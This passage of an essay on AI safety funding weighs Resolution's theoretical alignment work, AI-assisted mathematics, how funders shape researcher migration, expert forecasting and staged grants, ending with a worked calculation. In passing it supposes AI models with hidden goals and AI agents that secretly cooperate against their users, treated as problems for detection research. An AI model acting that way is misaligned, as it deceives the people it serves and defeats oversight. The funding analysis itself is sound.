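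One of Resolution's aims is to prove *asymptotic guarantees*, meaning that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then change how people train real systems so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

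### Can AI mathematicians speed it up?

Resolution thinks theory can catch up mainly because of automation. It cites the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and a 2026 result in pure mathematics. An AI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the maximum number of pairs among a given number of points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had tried the problem himself, called the disproof "a really impressive piece of work" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

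Irving told 80,000 Hours that this might help theory more than experiments, because AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs. He also thinks theory may still have easy discoveries left, because so few people have looked. The AI companies do hardly any theory, which he attributes to their long success with experiments.

However, the Erdős problem came with a precise statement. Alignment researchers have not agreed on the right statements to prove. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models have much less of the necessary judgement than the best human researchers. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system.

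The gain therefore depends on how much of the work is proving. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes proving ten times as fast. A project will then take 19% as long as before if proving takes up 90% of a theorist's time (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10), but 73% as long if it takes up 30%. Faster proofs could also help people choose definitions, because a theorist could discover in an afternoon that a promising definition has absurd consequences. The results in mathematics have probably made theoretical alignment more tractable, but by much less than they have changed mathematics.

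They also don't remove MIRI's worry about time, since the same progress that speeds up the theorists brings dangerous systems closer. Irving's best guess is that superintelligence will arrive in two to three years, and Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work soon enough.

The appeal to automation was made about two years before Resolution put it to a funder, which is one good reason not to dismiss it as an excuse made up afterwards. When MIRI announced the end of its team in 2024, a supporter who had drafted an open letter against the decision wrote that this research should be ready for when AI could assist with it.

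### Are researchers following the money?

Resolution's first researchers had committed to joining before Coefficient Giving's grant was public, so the grant was not why they came. They came from UK AISI and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. They were already working on alignment, so their move added nobody to the field.

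The next hires will be harder to interpret. Resolution offers pay well above the norms for non-profits and universities. It opened its first hiring round about two weeks after its launch, according to *Geoffrey Irving’s Shortform*. It wants experienced people, has no plans to train beginners, and admits that it may compete with other groups for the same few researchers. It could therefore double in size while theoretical alignment as a whole hardly grows.

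Mathematicians are a better place to look for real migration, and some were interested before the large grants. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for nearly six weeks at the end of 2025, and its organisers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. Some money was already available by then, though on a smaller scale. UK AISI had launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with over £15 million, which later grew to £27 million. About £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists complexity theory, game theory and cryptography among the subjects the fund covers. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* now advertises two-year research posts in mathematics for AI safety. Such a post would suit a young mathematician who needs a job, even if the problems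 turn out not to be soluble.

The most prominent arrival is Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026 and soon afterwards announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. He may also have felt some pressure to leave his old field. Quanta Magazine's *Jacob Tsimerman Wins 2026 Fields Medal for André-Oort Conjecture Proof* (2026) reports that the rise of AI that may outdo any human at solving problems had him questioning his future in mathematics. He could have both motives without believing that alignment is tractable.

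In September he became scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after their first conversation. These professors are close to the kind of people Wentworth wanted, so the institute will be a rough test of whether skill was what the field lacked.

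The visiting mathematicians' arrival alone will be weak evidence of tractability, because a professor on a funded visit gives up only one semester and can return to a permanent job. Arrivals at Resolution will be ambiguous too, because successful hiring helps to release the remaining $52 million, which can then pay for more hiring. Better evidence will come from which problems the visiting mathematicians choose and how many are still working on them a year after the semester ends.

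## How an alignment funder can weigh a surge

A funder that sees researchers moving into a subfield should first check how many of them it paid to go there. If it set up 20 fellowships in interpretability and finds 20 new people there two years later, the growth mostly reflects its own earlier judgment and adds little evidence that the subfield is tractable. This matters in practice in AI safety because a few funders pay for most of the work outside AI companies.

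### How much of the surge the funder caused

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main grantmakers and estimates what each gave. (Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public.) The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient Giving's share down to 54%. Many of these numbers are guesses, and the totals cover policy and training as well as research.

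The other funders are also less independent than they appear on the list. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. BlueDot Impact has its own row in the table, but Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million in 2025 and handed its career-change grants over to BlueDot in September 2026.

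Counting an organisation's funders can mislead for the same reason. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Manifund's Trace database of public AI safety grant records, lists 11 funders for a group that trains reporters, but Coefficient Giving provided 89% of the $26 million. The small donors also did not all decide independently. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 after reporters from the programme had interviewed him and asked better questions than their senior colleagues. A month later Marcus Abramovitch gave $7,500 and called Hobbhahn's grant "a great sign". Abramovitch had also talked to the centre's director for an hour and a half, so his donation provided some new information, but less than if he had decided without knowing about Hobbhahn's grant.

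Funders influence researchers before they award any grants. In its call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) put a star beside its favourite topics and a dagger beside those for which it set a high bar, and encouraged applicants with a choice to avoid the daggers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. Grantmakers also think of projects themselves and recruit founders to run them. If a few dozen grantmakers who talk to each other come to like a topic, researchers may surge into it a year later without having formed their own view of it.

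A lack of grants can be equally uninformative. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding in that area, although it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. *We're building grantmaking.ai* expects billions of dollars of new money and too few people to allocate it well. Grantmakers in that position will be tempted to fund the subfields that researchers are crowding into, because that takes less time than reading the research.

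Follow-on grants need the same care. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents Timaeus as one of its successes. Four people gave the group its first $143,000 in 2023, and it later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The later grant is a good sign that the four people can spot what a larger funder will like, but it is weaker evidence about the research because it reflects another funder's opinion rather than a research result.

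A funder can correct for its own influence by checking who paid for each new researcher. Suppose a subfield has grown from 20 people to 60. Of the 40 arrivals, 25 hold the funder's fellowships, nine work for organisations it started, and six relied on other funding or their own savings. Only those six need explaining, because the other 34 would probably have joined whichever subfield the funder had chosen.

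Applications are more informative than arrivals. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* says the programme places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and roughly 600 applicants for empirical research reached its third round of selection in 2026. With so many applicants, the number of new interpretability researchers depends on the number of interpretability mentors. A funder would learn more by looking at which mentors the strongest applicants ranked first when they could have worked with any of them.

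### What a move costs

A researcher's move into a subfield is better evidence of tractability if the move was hard to make. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how hard it is for biomedical scientists to change topics. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes requests applications on a narrow one, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for it. Myers studied 453 of these requests from 2006 to 2009. He used the software that finds similar articles in PubMed to measure how close each request was to a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

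Scientists applied mainly for work close to what they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. More money also raised the chance, but by much less. In the study's appendix, Myers calculates that expected funding would have to quadruple to offset one standard deviation of extra distance from a scientist's past work. That distance is a small change of topic. For someone who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one for the monkey relative of HIV.

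Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft that estimated this change would cost an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to make a 30% change, which is more than the NIH's common grants provide. Winners shifted towards the requested topic, but the shift faded after four or five years.

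An alignment funder would probably pay less than these prices. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, while many alignment researchers need only a computer and some rented processors. NIH staff also told Myers that they often used the requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may have already disliked the topics.

Researchers who change fields also risk doing worse work. *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Ryan Hill and colleagues, examined about 26 million scientific papers. It measured how far each paper was from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited over the previous three years. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the most distant. The pattern was similar for patents and for research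 on COVID-19, where papers in general drew many citations but those furthest from their authors' earlier work did less well.

Some of the gap may exist because researchers change topic when their old work is going badly. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, also argues that the paper neglected the benefits of moving and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. Still, an established researcher can expect a few less successful years after a large move, and someone who accepts them without extra pay presumably has a reason.

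A newcomer with a funded place gives up much less. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people switching to AI safety or biosecurity. According to Manifund, the application takes about 45 minutes and applicants hear back after 12 days on average.

To use invented numbers, suppose that 6% of established researchers who look hard at a tractable subfield move into it without being paid to, compared with 2% for an intractable one. Each such move has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of tractability. Suppose also that 90% of newcomers accept a funded place if the subfield is tractable and 80% if it is not. Each acceptance has a ratio of about 1.1, so about nine independent acceptances would provide as much evidence as one established researcher's move.

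The ratio of 3 applies only if the researcher gave up work worth keeping. Tumour virologists had little to lose when they took up oncogenes, and neither does a mathematician who expects AI to take over mathematics. The researcher might also have moved because they believe alignment is important, though that wouldn't explain why they chose this alignment problem over another.

Paying researchers to move into a subfield can be worthwhile even though their move is weak evidence of whether the subfield is tractable. Myers found signs that the NIH's targeted money attracted more productive scientists, perhaps enough to more than cover the extra cost.

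### A promising subfield can be a poor place for the next grant

A funder who is sure that a subfield is tractable still has to ask what one more researcher would add. The philosopher Philip Kitcher considered this question in 1990. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule, some using X-ray pictures and others building models. Each method's chance of success depends on how many people use it. If every chemist chooses the method more likely to work, nobody is left on the other, where a few people might have done more good.

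Suppose that *n* researchers give an approach the following chance of success:

*m*(1 − e^(−0.05*n*))

Here *m* is the highest chance of success the approach could reach. A popular approach with *m* = 0.6 and 100 researchers has a 59.6% chance, and one more person adds about 0.0002. A small approach with *m* = 0.2 and 10 researchers has only a 7.9% chance, but one more person adds about 0.006. The next researcher therefore adds about thirty times as much to the small approach, even though it is much less likely to succeed.

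Kitcher suggested that ambition can help. A chemist who wants credit will consider joining a less promising method because fewer colleagues would share the credit. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and in 2003 Michael Strevens argued that giving credit only to the first discoverer is useful because it draws more people to the stronger approach.

The table applies these ideas to the same 110 researchers. It assumes that the two approaches are independent ways to solve one problem, that each is equally likely to be first if both succeed, and that people working on the same approach split its credit equally.

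| How researchers choose | Popular approach | Small approach | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the approach more likely to work | 110 | 0 | 59.8% |
| Each seeks credit, and only the first success earns it | 102 | 8 | 62.3% |
| The starting position | 100 | 10 | 62.8% |
| Each seeks credit, and any success earns it | 92 | 18 | 64.2% |
| The best division | 73 | 37 | 65.4% |

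Seeking credit spreads researchers across approaches, as Kitcher expected, but not enough. With these numbers, Strevens's rule concentrates them too much, because the popular approach already has more people than it can use. A funder doesn't need personal credit, so it can pay for positions that credit-seeking researchers leave unfilled.

This comparison depends on the rate of 0.05, which sets how quickly useful work runs out. At that rate, 14 people reach half of the highest possible chance. If the rate were 0.005, it would take 139 people. At that lower rate, the next researcher would add about 0.0018 to the popular approach's chance and 0.0009 to the small one's, so the popular approach would be the better choice.

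There is some evidence that crowding does harm. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went increasingly to papers that were already famous, and new ideas found it harder to displace old ones. They suggested that overloaded readers fall back on work everybody knows. But their large fields publish tens of thousands of papers a year, while interpretability has a few hundred researchers. (Evans also helped to develop the diffusion index, so this is not a fully separate line of evidence.)

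Competition can also make the work worse. In the model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most people, who then rush for fear that someone else will publish first. Hill and Stein tested this on the structures of proteins and other large molecules, whose quality biologists can measure objectively. Scientists spent less time on the most promising structures, and the results were less accurate. The effect was smaller among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, so a funder can probably reduce it by offering such jobs.

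However, people in a large field can share tools. Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 using far more computing than most academic groups could afford, then let anyone use them. If a subfield needs a tool that takes 15 people to build, the first 14 may achieve almost nothing until the fifteenth joins and makes their work useful. The formula above cannot describe this, because under it the first person always adds the most. For a very small subfield, a funder should therefore ask how large a team the first serious project needs, and pay for the whole team or none of it.

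### Asking people separately

Ten researchers who each judge a subfield for themselves can provide far more evidence than a thousand who follow one another. A funder can get independent judgements fairly easily by asking advisers to write down the probability that the subfield is tractable before they talk to each other or learn what the funder thinks.

A funder consulting advisers needs a question whose answer somebody can check, such as "By the end of 2027, will a method from this subfield detect hidden goals more often than an ordinary probe does, on models prepared by an outside group?" A vaguer question, such as "Is interpretability promising?", makes it easy for advisers to repeat the general opinion.

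The best evidence for this kind of forecasting comes from attempts to repeat published experiments. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in which social scientists predicted whether 103 findings would replicate. About half did. Prediction markets, where the forecasters bet against one another, predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. The average of private survey answers correlated with the outcomes nearly as well as the market forecasts did (0.56 compared with 0.58), and a survey is easier for a funder to run. But these forecasters were predicting the result of a specific experiment that somebody was about to carry out. They would probably do worse at predicting whether a whole subfield will succeed in ten years.

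AI safety researchers have trouble agreeing even about single projects. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of the researchers scored each proposal privately, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

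Discussion alone did not help, as overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which a confident judge had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Agreement on these 92 pairs was 77%.

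The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the AI models had the resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism of the 53% figure, but a busy funder may give many applications no more attention.

Even weak judges can be useful in numbers. If two people make independent mistakes, agreeing 53% of the time is what one would expect if each were right about 62% of the time. (The sample is small enough that the true figure could be 50%.) Several such opinions would add up to something, provided that the mistakes really are independent. When a funder averages the estimates of *k* advisers whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is as good as that of

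*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent advisers. Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained under the same few people, are worth only 1.8. Adding a mathematician or a security engineer who has never worked in the subfield may help more than adding another five of its members.

AI reviewers can't yet fill the gap. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the 92 pairs, and most other models were close to chance. Asking many copies of one model wouldn't help much, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

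Giving several people their own budgets is another way to collect separate judgements. Manifund (2025) gave each of its regrantors, who are experts in AI safety, an independent budget of at least $100,000. But the platform also shows who has already donated and why. One donor on Manifund described their own opinion as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Hiding other people's donations until a regrantor has written down a score would preserve more of that regrantor's own judgement.

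### Paying in stages

A funder who is still unsure can buy better evidence by funding work in stages. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new AI safety organisations, offers $200,000 to $2 million at the first stage, up to $20 million at the second, and $200 million or more at the third. The small first payment is only useful if everyone knows what result would justify the next one.

The funder and the researchers should therefore agree on the test before work begins. They need to choose a baseline, let an outside group prepare the test cases, and write down what would count as failure. Research on sparse autoencoders and on the genetics of depression would probably have gone better with such tests from the start.

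Theoretical research rarely has a baseline, so a funder could instead ask whether a proposed definition handles the known counterexamples and whether mathematicians outside the group that proposed it can use it to prove new results.

Short stages can push researchers toward safe projects. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths and asked how each would change their plans. Longer grants made only the tenured academics more willing to take risks. Longer grants and larger grants both made academics less concerned with speed. A junior researcher whose job ends if a one-year test fails has good reason to choose a project that is certain to work, and the funder would then get another easy result instead of the information it wanted.

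In 2011, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced more of the most-cited papers, but also more flops. The institute chose them partly for their promise, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of its grant terms. It still suggests that a funder should decide on a subfield in stages without making each person's salary depend on every stage.

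When a project stops, its junior staff tend to suffer first. Tham (2020) studied NIH-funded laboratories whose money arrived late. In the roughly two years around the delay, these laboratories spent more than 20% less in an average month and more than 90% less at the worst point, mostly by paying employees less. Laboratories with other grants cut less, but a young alignment organisation may have only one funder.

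A grant can protect these people by guaranteeing their pay for some months after a failed test and giving them time to publish the failure. Five junior researchers on $100,000 a year would cost $250,000 for six months. If the project has an even chance of stopping, the expected cost is $125,000, or about 2% of a $6 million grant. The funder benefits too, because researchers whose pay is secure are more likely to admit that the method doesn't work.

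### A calculation for an invented subfield

Suppose a subfield is working on how to detect when AI agents secretly cooperate against their users, and it has grown from 20 full-time researchers to 60 in two years. A funder could spend $6 million to add ten more researchers for three years. Its other options would raise the chance of solving an equally important problem by about 0.2 percentage points per $1 million, so to match them, this grant has to raise the chance of solving the detection problem by at least 1.2 points.

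The funder starts with a 20% chance that the problem is tractable. Most of the newcomers hold funded fellowships, so it gives the surge a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Two established security researchers left other work to join, though nobody paid them to. One had worked for the other, and both were already worried about AI, so the funder gives their two moves a combined ratio of 1.5. Six outsiders make private forecasts, which are moderately favourable but probably share some errors.

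| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the problem is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 20% |
| The surge | 1.1 | 22% |
| Two unpaid moves | 1.5 | 29% |
| Six private forecasts | 1.6 | 40% |

Suppose that, if the problem is tractable, *n* researchers have a 1 − e^(−0.03*n*) chance of solving it in time. Going from 60 researchers to 70 then raises the chance from 83.5% to 87.8%, a gain of 4.3 points. If the problem is intractable, the extra people add nothing. With a 40% probability that the problem is tractable, the grant adds 0.40 × 4.3, or about 1.7 points, which is enough to justify it.

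All of these inputs are uncertain. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Input | Range | Points gained from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the surge | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Likelihood ratio of the unpaid moves | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Likelihood ratio of the forecasts | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Starting estimate | 10% to 30% | 1.0 to 2.3 |
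| Rate at which useful work runs out | 0.01 to 0.10 | 2.1 to 0.06 |

No plausible reading of the surge changes the decision. The starting estimate matters, because a funder who starts at 10% should refuse the grant. But the rate at which useful work runs out matters by far the most, since it changes the grant's value more than thirtyfold.

The funder could also pay $2 million for the first year and make the other $4 million depend on a test. Suppose the researchers would pass with 80% probability if the problem is tractable and 20% if it is not. A pass raises the estimated probability that the problem is tractable from 40% to 73%, and the remaining $4 million is then worth 3.1 points. A failure lowers that probability to 14%, and the money is then worth only 0.6 points. The funder should stop in that case, because the money would be worth 0.8 points elsewhere.

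If the work achieves nothing lasting unless it continues past the first year, and the funder spends any money it saves on its other options, the staged plan is worth about 1.8 points in total. Paying for everything at once is worth 1.7, so the test helps only a little. If useful work runs out at a rate of 0.10, the test doesn't help at all, because even after a pass the extra people would add only 0.1 points.

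The grant stops being worthwhile when that rate reaches about 0.04. At 0.03, it takes 23 researchers to reach half of the achievable chance, and at 0.04 it takes 17. Nobody could measure such a difference in a real subfield, so a funder should treat this grant as a close call. The funder could estimate the rate roughly by finding out what the last ten arrivals worked on and whether anyone else would have done it. It could also ask the subfield's leaders which existing projects they would drop if they lost ten people. Asking what they would do with ten more is less informative, because almost any leader can list new projects.
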